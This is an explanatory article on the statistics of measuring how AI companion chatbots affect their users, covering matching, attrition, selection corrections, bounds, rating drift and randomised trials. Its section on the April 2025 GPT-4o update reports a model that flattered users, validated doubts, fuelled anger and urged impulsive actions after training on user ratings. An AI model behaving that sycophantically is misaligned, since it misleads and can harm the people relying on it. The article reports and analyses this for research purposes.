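The researchers used two methods in succession. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with a given history will join. Yuan and colleagues estimated it from how much people had posted, the words they used and how often their earlier posts showed signs of distress. They grouped people with similar scores and compared joiners with non-joiners inside each group. Difference-in-differences then compares how much the two sides changed, so that any fixed gap between them cancels out:

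effect = (joiners after − joiners before) − (non-joiners after − non-joiners before)

Here is an invented example with 100 joiners and 200 non-joiners. The figures are the percentage of posts that express loneliness:

| | Joiners before | Joiners after | Non-joiners before | Non-joiners after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely to join** (80 joiners, 20 non-joiners) | 10 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| **Unlikely to join** (20 joiners, 180 non-joiners) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

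1. Ignore the groups and compare everyone afterwards. The joiners average 11.2 per cent and the non-joiners 2.9, a gap of 8.3 points.
2. Compare people only within their own row. The gap is now 2 points in each, so 6.3 of the 8.3 points arose because most joiners were the kind of people who were likely to join.
3. Subtract the gap that existed beforehand, which was 1 point in each row. That leaves an estimated effect of 1 point.

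In the real data, matching left 70 groups containing 1,984 of the Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people from each comparison group. It reduced the largest difference between Replika users and the others on any characteristic from 0.42 of a standard deviation to 0.23, just inside the usual limit of 0.25. The 0.42 difference is direct evidence that people who came to the Replika forums differed from the others beforehand. But it is the largest difference among several hundred characteristics, so it doesn't show that they were lonelier.

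After matching, Yuan and colleagues report that loneliness language was 63 to 106 per cent higher among Replika users, depending on the comparison group, and suicidal language was 28 to 52 per cent higher. The difference-in-differences estimates for loneliness were 0.44 to 0.58, apparently in percentage points of posts. These estimates are consistent with the large percentage increases if few posts express loneliness, because a small absolute difference is then a large relative one. Language about other people also increased relative to every comparison group, which the researchers count as a benefit.

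The paper also lists a mean difference for each group, probably the change from the year before to the year after. If so, loneliness language hardly changed among Replika users (0.03) but fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.43, 0.47 and 0.30). Most of the reported increase would then come from the decline in the comparison groups.

Matching can create such a gap even when Replika has no effect. Suppose a man who is lonely every year joins Replika and is matched with a film fan whose earlier posts look like his because of one bad year. The following year, the film fan returns to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean, while the lonely man stays as he was. The difference between them then looks like an effect of Replika.

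The joining date is also uncertain because it is when someone first appeared in a Replika forum. Some people may have been using the app for months by then, so their "before" year would include the chatbot's effects. A specific event, such as a problem with the app, may also have prompted them to post.

### A breakup at the moment of joining

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without Replika, the joiners' loneliness would have changed by the same amount, on average, as their matches'. This assumption, called parallel trends, allows the two groups to start at different levels, but nothing other than Replika can change the average gap between them afterwards.

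A breakup could lead someone to download Replika and also make her lonelier. Suppose two women have similar posting histories, with 6 per cent of each woman's posts expressing loneliness. In June, one of them loses her partner, downloads Replika and introduces herself on the forum. Over the next year, 9 per cent of her posts express loneliness, while her match stays at 6 per cent. The estimated effect of Replika is an increase of 3 points. If she would have reached 9 per cent without Replika, the true effect is zero. If she would have reached 11 per cent, Replika reduced her loneliness by 2 points, and the estimate is in the wrong direction.

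If a breakup leads someone to join, matching users with non-users on the previous year's data can't account for it, because the breakup had not happened yet. Subtracting the earlier gap between the two groups can't either, because that removes only differences that stay constant. Economists who evaluate job-training schemes face a similar problem, since people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped.

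Yuan and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting the groups' outcomes over the year before joining, and saw no sign that they were already diverging. That is evidence against a slow decline that began many months earlier, but the two women's lines would also have run together until June. The plots used smoothed data, which can flatten a sharp rise in the last few weeks. They also used a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent looks as large as one from 10 to 20, although the second is five times as large in percentage points.

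The three comparison groups help test other explanations, such as a general enthusiasm for chatbots or a change in mood across Reddit, which should also show up among ChatGPT users or film fans. But none of the groups consists of people who had just been through a breakup and did not join. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the effects of other life events at the time, and that their study can't establish causality. They considered random assignment impractical and unethical for companions, though other researchers have since carried out randomised trials.

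In Folk and Dunn's panel, people tended to feel less socially connected four months after a breakup, but they did not use chatbots more. That makes breakups a less likely explanation for the panel's own results, which also took account of moves, new relationships and new children. The finding does less to rule out breakups as an explanation for the Reddit study's results. The panel might miss a burst of chatbot use that followed a breakup within the same four months. People who write about "my Replika" are also a small, devoted group, and their reasons for joining could easily disappear in an average across 2,000 adults.

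## Who stays: what is missed when leavers go unmeasured

People can leave a companion app at any time, and researchers can lose track of them in several ways. In a year-long study of Replika users, one participant might delete the app in March but keep answering the surveys. Another might ignore the surveys but keep talking to his Replika every night. A third might answer every survey but open the app once a fortnight instead of every day.

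*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) separated two of these losses in trials of health websites. Nonusage attrition means people stop using the product, and dropout attrition means they stop answering the researchers. Both can be very large. Only 12 of the 1,161 users of a twelve-week online programme for panic disorder completed it. Of 19,607 people who came across the depression programme MoodGYM on the open web, 97 finished all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 in a trial where research assistants contacted participants. People in a study may therefore keep using a companion app much longer than ordinary users do.

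Eysenbach expected non-use and study dropout to go together, because someone who loses interest in a product will often lose interest in the study too. But they affect the results differently. *Attrition Revisited*, a paper about an online alcohol trial, explains that non-use makes researchers underestimate what a product could do for people who used it as intended. When people don't answer the final survey, researchers can't know what effect the product had on them.

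The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, makes a similar distinction. When patients stop taking a drug, researchers have to decide what that means for the effect they want to measure, whereas patients who withdraw from the study leave missing data. The woman who deleted Replika in March can still report her loneliness in December, and her answer helps show how the app affects everyone who tries it, including people who give it up.

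Using an app less is harder to notice than quitting it. Someone who goes from fifty messages a day to two a week still counts as a monthly user, but has almost no effect on any average taken over messages or ratings.

### A year with Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions*, by the same team as the earlier survey of Character.AI users, reports both kinds of attrition. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,182 American users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half had already used the platform for more than a year. When the researchers surveyed them again an average of twelve months later, 439 people (37 per cent) responded, of whom 108 had quit and 331 were still users. The paper describes the 108 in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots, but some could have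 left Character.AI for a different chatbot.

Most of the people who didn't return, about 704 of 743, were no longer active on Prolific, so the team couldn't contact them. They made up almost 60 per cent of the original participants. They may have left Prolific for reasons unrelated to chatbots, but the people who returned to the study still differed from those who didn't. After adjustment for the other factors, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start had 37 per cent lower odds of returning. People whose well-being was one standard deviation higher had 27 per cent lower odds.

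Among the 439 who returned, those who used the product more intensively at the start were nevertheless more likely to still be using it a year later (odds ratio 1.95, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.64). Using chatbots for companionship and confiding in them did not significantly predict continued use.

The people most likely to stay with the product were less likely to stay in the study, which is the opposite of what Eysenbach's account would suggest. A company looking at its remaining users would see too many heavy users. The people who remained in the study included too few heavy users and too many people who had been unhappy at the start.

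### Did users become less happy?

Average well-being across six questions, each scored from 1 to 7, fell from about 4.8 in the first survey to 4.4 in the second. Life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 and a sense of belonging from 4.50 to 3.82. The first set of means covers all 1,182 participants and the second covers only the 439 who returned, so the fall mixes changes within people with a change in who answered. It doesn't, by itself, show that a year of talking to chatbots made people less happy. The average age also fell, from 30.2 to 28.7, because the participants who returned were younger on average than the full group.

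A rough calculation suggests that the change in who answered could account for most of the 0.4-point fall. If the link between well-being and returning were the same without the adjustments, the people who returned would have started about a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly a quarter of a point, below the whole sample. A fair comparison would set the 439 people's second answers against their own first answers.

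The main analyses don't depend on these means, because they relate each person's later answers to their earlier ones. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended, a year later, to use them more intensively (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), use them more for companionship (0.32) and confide in them more (0.28). Among the 331 continuing users, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A change in who was counted can't explain that rise, since these were the same people, but all of them had chosen to keep using chatbots.

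Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being after adjustment for early well-being and later use. The link was instead indirect, through later use. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users (0.42 in this model), and heavier use at the second survey went with slightly lower well-being (−0.08). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of −0.03. By comparison, the coefficient for a person's own earlier well-being was 0.75. The indirect association was also small but statistically significant for confiding in chatbots and for companionship as identified from people's own descriptions. It was not significant when based on people's answers about why they used chatbots.

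Heavier use also went with less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The researchers consider this consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But they measured all three in the same later survey, and the first survey hadn't asked about time with others. The same pattern would appear if people became unhappy, withdrew from friends and then turned to a chatbot.

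To address the timing, the researchers simulated people's use between the surveys as a mixture of their first and second answers. Use was still associated with lower well-being in every version, but the association weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. It would also weaken in this way if unhappiness at the time of the second survey were driving use. The researchers had no record of changes to Character.AI's models during the year, which could have affected both use and well-being.

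In the main analyses, the researchers scored later use as zero for the 108 people who had quit. When they repeated the analyses with only the 331 continuing users, the coefficient linking later use to well-being strengthened from −0.08 to −0.12. Including the people who quit therefore weakened the link, which suggests that they were not as well off as the trend among continuing users would predict for people with no use. Leaving a chatbot may do less good than that trend implies, or unhappy people may have been more likely to leave.

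### Correcting for people who did not return

The researchers tried to account for the missing participants with a method that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It uses two equations, one for whether a person returns and one for the outcome:

the person returns if z + v > 0

outcome = (the part that measured characteristics predict) + u

Here z is the tendency to return predicted from measured characteristics, v is everything unmeasured that affects returning, and u is everything unmeasured that affects the outcome. If v and u are related, the people who return will have unusual outcomes even after adjustment for everything in the data. For example, conscientious people might be more likely both to answer a second survey and to be satisfied with their lives.

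Nobody can observe v, but the fact that someone returned gives information about it. A person with a 90 per cent chance of returning needs no special explanation for doing so. A person with a 10 per cent chance who returns anyway probably had a strong unmeasured reason. The expected size of v among people who return is the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

The numerator is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and the denominator is the probability of returning. The ratio is about 0.2 for the person with a 90 per cent chance of returning and 1.75 for the person with a 10 per cent chance. Adding λ to the outcome equation as another characteristic removes the bias if the method's assumptions hold.

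The method assumes that v and u are jointly normal. In practice, it also needs an exclusion restriction, meaning a characteristic that affects whether people return but does not directly affect the outcome. Without one, λ is only a curved function of characteristics that may already be in the outcome equation, and the correction depends entirely on the shape of the curve. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) studied how Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, affected wages, which he could observe only for people with jobs. He could not find an exclusion restriction because everything that predicted employment, such as education or a criminal record, could also have affected wages.

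For this purpose, the Character.AI study uses the number of tasks a person had previously had approved on Prolific. This number is in the equation for returning but not in the equations for outcomes. People with one standard deviation more approvals had about twice the odds of returning. But the number may also be related to the outcomes, because someone who has completed thousands of paid surveys may be short of money or spend a lot of time at home, either of which could affect well-being.

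The results give some reason for this concern. In the equations for well-being, the coefficient on λ was close to zero, which suggests little bias if the assumptions are right. In the equations for time spent with others, it was 0.15 to 0.18 and statistically significant. An unmeasured trait, such as sociability, could have made people both more likely to return and more likely to spend time with others. Or people who do fewer paid surveys, and so have higher values of λ, may have more time to spend with others. In that case the number of approvals is a poor variable to use in the correction, which could itself introduce bias. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

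### Why random assignment does not protect a comparison of stayers

Random assignment doesn't keep two groups alike if the treatment affects who remains. In the earlier example of an affectionate and a plainer model, departures alone created a difference between the groups. Departures can also hide a real effect or make it appear reversed.

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented example of a drug trial. The outcome is a quality-of-life score after two years, which exists only for patients who are still alive. There are four types of patient:

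| What happens to the patient | Share of patients | Average score with the drug | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survives either way** | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| **Survives only with the drug** | 40% | 600 | none |
| **Survives only without the drug** | 20% | none | 800 |
| **Dies either way** | 20% | none | none |

Only patients who would survive either way have a score under both conditions, and the drug raises their average from 700 to 900. In a randomised trial, the treated survivors also include twice as many people who score 600, so they average 700 overall. The untreated survivors include an equal number of people who score 800, for an average of 750. Comparing survivors would therefore make the drug appear to lower quality of life by 50 points.

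For a trial of companion models, replace survival with staying. Some people would stay with either a warm model or a neutral one, some only with the warm model, some only with the neutral one, and some with neither. These groups are principal strata, an idea that Constantine Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. Membership depends on what a person would do under both conditions, so the assigned model can't alter it. With S as 1 if a person stays and 0 if they leave, and Y as their approval of the chatbot's replies, the effect among people who would stay under either model is:

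average of [Y(warm) − Y(neutral)] among people with S(warm) = 1 and S(neutral) = 1

This differs from the gap between people who actually stay with each model, because those groups can contain different types of people. Random assignment shows how many people stay with each model, but *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how many would stay whichever model they were assigned. Someone who stays with the warm model might not have stayed with the neutral one.

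Whether researchers need this effect depends on the outcome. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes an outcome that exists but goes unrecorded from one that is undefined. A woman who left a companion app in March still has a level of loneliness in June. If researchers survey everyone they originally assigned, they can compare the full groups without using principal strata. But her opinion of the replies she would have received in June is undefined unless someone shows her such replies.

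Some statisticians object to focusing on people who would always stay, a group that is an example of a *principal stratum*. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* quotes Mats Stensrud and Oliver Dukes's complaint that such strata "are not observable when the [treatment] decision is made". A company choosing between two models therefore can't offer one only to people who would have stayed with both. It also needs to know what happens to everyone else.

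One alternative in the FDA guidance is to make leaving part of the outcome, for example by counting every departure as disapproval. Rubin resists giving dead patients a score of zero because that mixes facts with value judgements. Scoring departures from a companion app involves a similar and perhaps harder judgement, since someone may leave because the chatbot upset them or because they have made friends and no longer want it.

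### How far wrong the comparison could be

Lee found a way to narrow the range of possible answers without identifying who would always stay. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to a warm companion model and 1,000 to a neutral one. After six months, 600 people still use the warm model and 500 still use the neutral one. Of the 600, 100 give the warm model an approval score of 90, 400 give it 60 and 100 give it 30, so their average is 60. The 500 give the neutral model an average of 55, so the simple comparison favours the warm model by 5 points.

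Lee's method assumes that the choice of model affects staying in only one direction. Here, that means anyone who would stay with the neutral model would also stay with the warm one. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. All 500 people who stayed with the neutral model would have stayed with either, so their average of 55 is the right baseline.
2. Because assignment was random, about 500 of the warm model's 600 remaining users are also people who would have stayed with either. The other 100, or one in six, stayed only because the model was warm.
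3. Nobody knows which 100 these are. If they are the people who scored 90, the other 500 average 54, and the effect is −1.
4. If they are the people who scored 30, the other 500 average 66, and the effect is +11.

The effect among people who would stay with either model is therefore between −1 and +11. The warm model could have slightly lowered their approval or raised it by twice the simple comparison's estimate. Lee proves that these are the tightest possible limits under his assumptions. A larger trial would estimate both limits more precisely, but the gap between them would remain.

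The width of the range depends much more on the difference in retention between the groups than on how many people leave overall. In the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54 per cent of people 90 weeks after random assignment. But employment was almost the same in the two groups, so Lee's estimates of the effect on wages ran only from 4.2 to 4.3 per cent. A companion trial could lose half its users and still give a precise answer, if both models kept nearly the same number and the one-direction assumption held.

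That assumption is doubtful for companions, because affection may keep some people and drive others away. If each model kept 500 users, but the warm one kept people who enjoy endearments and the neutral one kept people who dislike them, the groups would be very different despite equal retention. As a partial check, Lee suggests comparing the characteristics that the remaining users in each group had before the trial. If these differ when retention is equal, the assumption is probably wrong.

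Without the assumption, the limits can be much wider. In the example, 400 of the 1,000 people assigned to the warm model left. As many as 400 of the 500 who stayed with the neutral model might also have left the warm one, so perhaps only 100 people in each group would have stayed with both. Those 100 could be the highest or the lowest scorers among those who stayed with the warm model. Even if everyone who stayed with the neutral model scored exactly 55, the effect could range from −25 to +35. Lee credits this approach to Junni Zhang and Rubin, and notes that it gives no useful limits unless the two retention rates add up to more than 100 per cent.

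In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, some participants didn't produce a document to score, and this rate differed between the groups. On one task, the treated group scored 4.96 points lower, and Lee's limits were −7.01 and −3.34, so the estimated effect was negative across the whole range. On another, the treated group scored 0.77 points higher, but the limits were −1.58 and +1.90, so the effect could be negative or positive. According to the paper, the one-direction assumption is also less clear-cut for that task.

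Information collected before the trial can narrow the limits. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) develops a way to calculate them separately for different kinds of people and then combine the results. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) describes work by Vira Semenova that also allows the effect on staying to differ in direction between groups, so a warm model could keep more of the people who like affection and fewer of those who don't. In Rubin's drug example, patients' quality of life before treatment is enough to tell the four types apart and recover the true effect of 200 points. Researchers running a companion trial are unlikely to find such a perfect predictor. But they could easily ask everyone beforehand how they feel about affectionate chatbots, and they would still have the answers of people who later left.

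## When ratings change: taste, standards, raters or model

Even if nobody joined or left a companion platform, its users' approval of affectionate replies could rise from six in ten in January to seven in ten in June. This could happen for four reasons, only some of which involve a change in the users.

Ratings may change because users' tastes have changed. A man who disliked being called "sweetheart" by his companion in January may enjoy it by June. The change is model-induced if he would still dislike it after six months with a plainer model.

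He may instead have started to use the rating buttons differently. Suppose the chatbot kept forgetting his name and repeating itself in March. By June he approves of replies that he would have called mediocre in January, although he enjoys them no more than he did then. Health researchers call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in scores that a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain. In the paper's example, a patient rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the agony of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The chatbot user's lower standard is also model-induced if the poor replies in March caused it, but it doesn't mean that he has grown fonder of endearments.

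Taste and standards are not always easy to separate. Sprangers and Schwartz's older definition of response shift includes changes in what people consider important. If a user comes to care more about a reply's warmth than about whether the chatbot remembered her birthday, her idea of a good reply has changed, and arguably her taste has too.

Average ratings may also change because different users choose to rate. Suppose users who like the affectionate tone rarely rated replies in January but rate them every night by June. The average rises although nobody's opinion of any reply has changed. This is a change in who rates, even if the model prompted it. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) reason similarly about Reddit, taking changes in how often a topic appears to reflect what users find worth posting about. At Chai, 84 per cent of users' star ratings were the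 maximum of four, which may partly reflect who chooses to rate.

Finally, the replies may have changed. If tuning has made the chatbot use "sweetheart" only at the right moment, a user with the same taste and standards will approve of its replies more often. The model caused that rise too, but without changing the user.

### Approval, return visits and attachment

Any of these explanations can apply to any measure a company uses, and the measures need not change together. Approval is how a user judges a reply they have just read. Whether they return also depends on habit, free time and the alternatives. Attachment concerns how they would feel if they lost the chatbot, which researchers usually have to ask about. A woman who dislikes her companion's new manner might press thumbs down every evening and still come back the next day because the app stores two years of their conversations.

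In Chai's experiments, the better of two methods for selecting a chatbot's replies depended on the measure. Irvine and colleagues tested each method against a chatbot that had no selection. Choosing replies likely to keep a conversation going made conversations 23.6 per cent longer and raised thirty-day retention by 12.1 per cent. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to replace made conversations only 3.6 per cent longer but raised retention by 24.7 per cent.

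Survey answers can also diverge, so any claim of "feedback drift" has to specify which measure changed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent over repeated sessions, but their ratings of the appropriateness of its replies stayed flat. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the month went on, but they became sadder about ending conversations.

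### The fixed-reply test

One way to correct for response shift is the "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again at the end of a study, using their new standard. Vanier and colleagues describe its origin in a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they considered the programme beneficial. Howard's team suspected that the programme had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic, and proposed the then-test. But the test relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved may recall their starting point as worse than it was.

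A company can avoid this problem if it has kept its AI companion's replies from January. In a fixed-reply test, it randomly samples replies from January and from June, along with the anonymised conversation that led up to each one. In June, it shows a mixture of both to users who joined in January and to people who have just signed up but haven't started chatting, without telling them which model wrote each reply or when. The company also chooses the raters at random and urges them all to answer, so that enthusiasts aren't overrepresented.

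Suppose the raters approve of these percentages of replies:

| | January's replies | June's replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Joined in January** | 66 | 74 |
| **Just joined** | 58 | 60 |

Each row shows one group of raters, and each column shows one set of replies. Newcomers approve of June's replies only 2 points more often than January's, so they see little improvement. January joiners approve more often than newcomers do, by 8 points for January's replies and 14 for June's. If January joiners were simply more lenient, the two gaps would probably be similar, so the wider gap for June's replies suggests that they particularly like the current style.

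The table doesn't show where that liking for affection came from. The January joiners may have acquired it by using the model, those who lacked it may have left, or people who joined in January may have been fonder of affection from the start. Testing the same people in January as well would show how much each person changed, but not why.

To show that a model changes how its users judge replies, the company would have to randomly assign newcomers to an affectionate or a plainer model in January. In June it would ask everyone in both groups, including those who had left, to rate the same stored replies. The difference between the groups' ratings would be the effect of using the affectionate model rather than the plainer one.

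An extra question would help to separate taste from standards. Raters could see an affectionate and a plain reply side by side, choose the better one, and say whether either is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, set out the logic, with q as the quality a person perceives in each answer and r as the lowest quality that person will accept:

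reject both answers if max(q₁, q₂) < r

otherwise prefer answer 1 if q₁ > q₂

If only r falls, the person approves more often but still prefers the same reply. If the person has come to like affection, q for the affectionate reply rises relative to q for the plain one, which can reverse the preference.

People can also rate a reply differently later because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated replies from 71 conversations and later rated them again. Only trust ratings changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. Some participants had followed the advice and discovered its flaws. Similarly, a man might approve of his companion's suggestion that he confront his brother, then change his mind after the argument.

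### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues ran the closest large-scale approximation to a fixed-reply test, though not on a companion platform. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models. Visitors then pick the better answer, call a tie or say both are bad. The researchers selected 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

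For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Yet in 2024, when people picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. A rising standard would produce this pattern. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but that result is based on far fewer votes.

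Individual voters became harsher, and the mix of voters also shifted toward harsher ones. Among voters seen over at least a month, harshness rose by 1.90 points a month after adjustment for who was voting and which models they saw. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month that passed before they joined. Changes in who was voting therefore can't explain the whole rise, although voters were identified by internet address, which several people may share.

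The models were fixed, but their replies varied because visitors kept writing new prompts. Adjusting for the prompts' language, difficulty and length reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.57 points. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws, and they had no record of which other AI systems the voters had used. Their explanation, that better models elsewhere raised people's expectations, is plausible but untested.

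Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4 per cent in the first month to 20.6 per cent in the last, even though the models had improved. An average model from the last month had an expected score of 78 per cent against an average model from the first. Harsher judging had roughly offset the better answers. On a companion platform, steady approval could likewise hide both better models and harsher users.

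Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift by estimating each month's change in harshness from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it from a given model's results. This cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A companion company could do something similar by mixing a few stored replies into each month's ratings, which would help it judge whether its new replies were better. But researchers asking whether the users had changed would need to study the drift that this correction removes.

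### How ratings train the next model

When a company trains a scoring model on users' ratings and then tunes its chatbot to score well, changes among the raters can affect the next model. The new replies may change users' tastes and standards, or which users stay and rate, and the next round of training uses their feedback. If the scoring model learns only from conversations and ratings, higher ratings from a more lenient public or a more enthusiastic set of raters can be mistaken for evidence of what makes a reply good. Training on ratings from both January and June can also combine judgments made by different standards.

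Meta's work on its AI characters shows one way the mix of raters can influence a model. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A scoring model could therefore predict ratings from the type of use alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. If users who role-play romances began to rate more often, the next scoring model might give replies higher scores just for being romantic.

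The team's scoring models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5 per cent of that month's choices, but with only 56 to 58 per cent of those from the next three months, where guessing would achieve 50. A later version trained on choices up to December agreed with about 74 per cent of both the September and the December choices. If the annotators' tastes had reversed, one model would probably have struggled to fit both sets, so it is more likely that the conversations and replies they were comparing had changed. Nie and colleagues credit the later model's agreement with both sets to keeping the annotators' instructions consistent, but ordinary users have no such instructions.

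A model can pick up users' habits without any ratings. When the team hid emojis from the scoring model, the chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations used for training.

Training on heart reactions clearly changed the replies of Meta's general assistant. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions. The moderately tuned version received 9.7 per cent more hearts per message than the untuned one, and the most heavily tuned version received 28 per cent more, or about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of one. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The tuned versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and the heaviest tuning lowered the helpfulness score by 16 per cent.

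Random assignment means the tuning caused the extra hearts, but the groups were reacting to different replies. To learn whether users' tastes had also changed, Meta would have had to show all three groups the same replies afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its general assistant, ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

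The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. It also included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

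OpenAI's pre-release tests had the same weakness as its training signal. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response.

Sycophancy alone doesn't prove that feedback shaped a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of openly documented models and found that it arose mainly before training on people's preferences, when the models learned from general text and example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evidence was mixed on whether models are sycophantic before they receive any feedback. These findings are about when sycophancy begins, so they are compatible with OpenAI's view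 that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made an existing tendency worse.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery they gradually learn to enjoy.

None of these companies reported measuring whether its model had changed its users' tastes or standards. OpenAI described thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Meta measured hearts in one project and a week's engagement in the other. Chai came closest, because it followed randomly assigned newcomers for thirty days and found that the retention advantage of its selected replies grew over time. That growth could reflect deepening attachment or just a constant difference in the share of users who leave each day. If 5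 per cent of the remaining users leave one chatbot each day and 4 per cent leave another, the second has 1 per cent more users after a day and 37 per cent more after thirty.

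## Experiments that assign or remove AI at random

Researchers outside the companies have looked for changes in users by randomly assigning people to chatbots, so that people's reasons for downloading a companion app can't explain the results. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran experiments for this reason in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Earlier studies had mostly interviewed or surveyed existing users.

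Random assignment also gives chatbots to people who would never have looked for one. Chatbots may affect these people differently than they affect people who would have chosen to use one.

### Whose effect a trial measures

Suppose 10 per cent of adults would choose a companion app if they came across one. A month with it lowers their loneliness by 5 points, because it fills evenings they would have spent alone. The other 90 per cent would not choose it, and a month of assigned use makes them 1 point lonelier, because it takes up time they would have spent with friends. A trial that assigns the app to a random sample of adults measures the average of the two effects:

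effect on people assigned = 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.4

The researchers would correctly conclude that the app makes the average adult slightly lonelier, but it would make the people likely to use it less lonely. With other numbers, a trial could find no harm on average even though the app harms the minority who choose to use it.

The effects can differ because people tend to choose products they expect to suit them, and because what a chatbot replaces varies from person to person. People who choose a companion also decide which character to talk to and for how long. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people how they used technology to cope with loneliness, most mentioned social media or YouTube, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. A trial that recruits from the general public will therefore include many people who would not have thought of using one.

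Existing users have also had time to adapt their lives to the chatbot. Researchers can study them by taking it away, but this measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. If a man lost touch with his friends during a year of nightly conversations, two weeks without the chatbot may not bring them back. Losing it suddenly could also cause distress he would not have felt if he had never used it.

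### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census by age, gender and race. They altered an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Adding the vector made the model joke, profess feelings, disclose things about itself and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

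Users can often get a chatbot to drop a style it has only been told to adopt. The researchers tested this with simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, so people in the trial probably received the warmth or coldness they were assigned.

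Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

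Of the 2,028 people who entered, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 1,820 of those (91 per cent) reached the final session. About 79 per cent completed every session. Dropout did not differ between the versions, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

The table shows the average difference between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
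|---|---|
| **How engaging, first session** | +11 |
| **How engaging, twentieth session** | +4 |
| **How helpful, whole month** | +0.2 (not significant) |
| **Feeling understood by the AI** | +10.3 |
| **Sadness that conversations had finished** | +6.0 |
| **Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future** | +5.8 |

The warm versions lost much of their lead because people found them less engaging over time (down 0.17 points per session) and the cold ones more engaging (up 0.19). Participants more likely tired of the warm style and got used to the cold one than became harsher judges, which would have lowered both ratings. However, they rated a new conversation each day, so the later warm conversations may also have been more repetitive.

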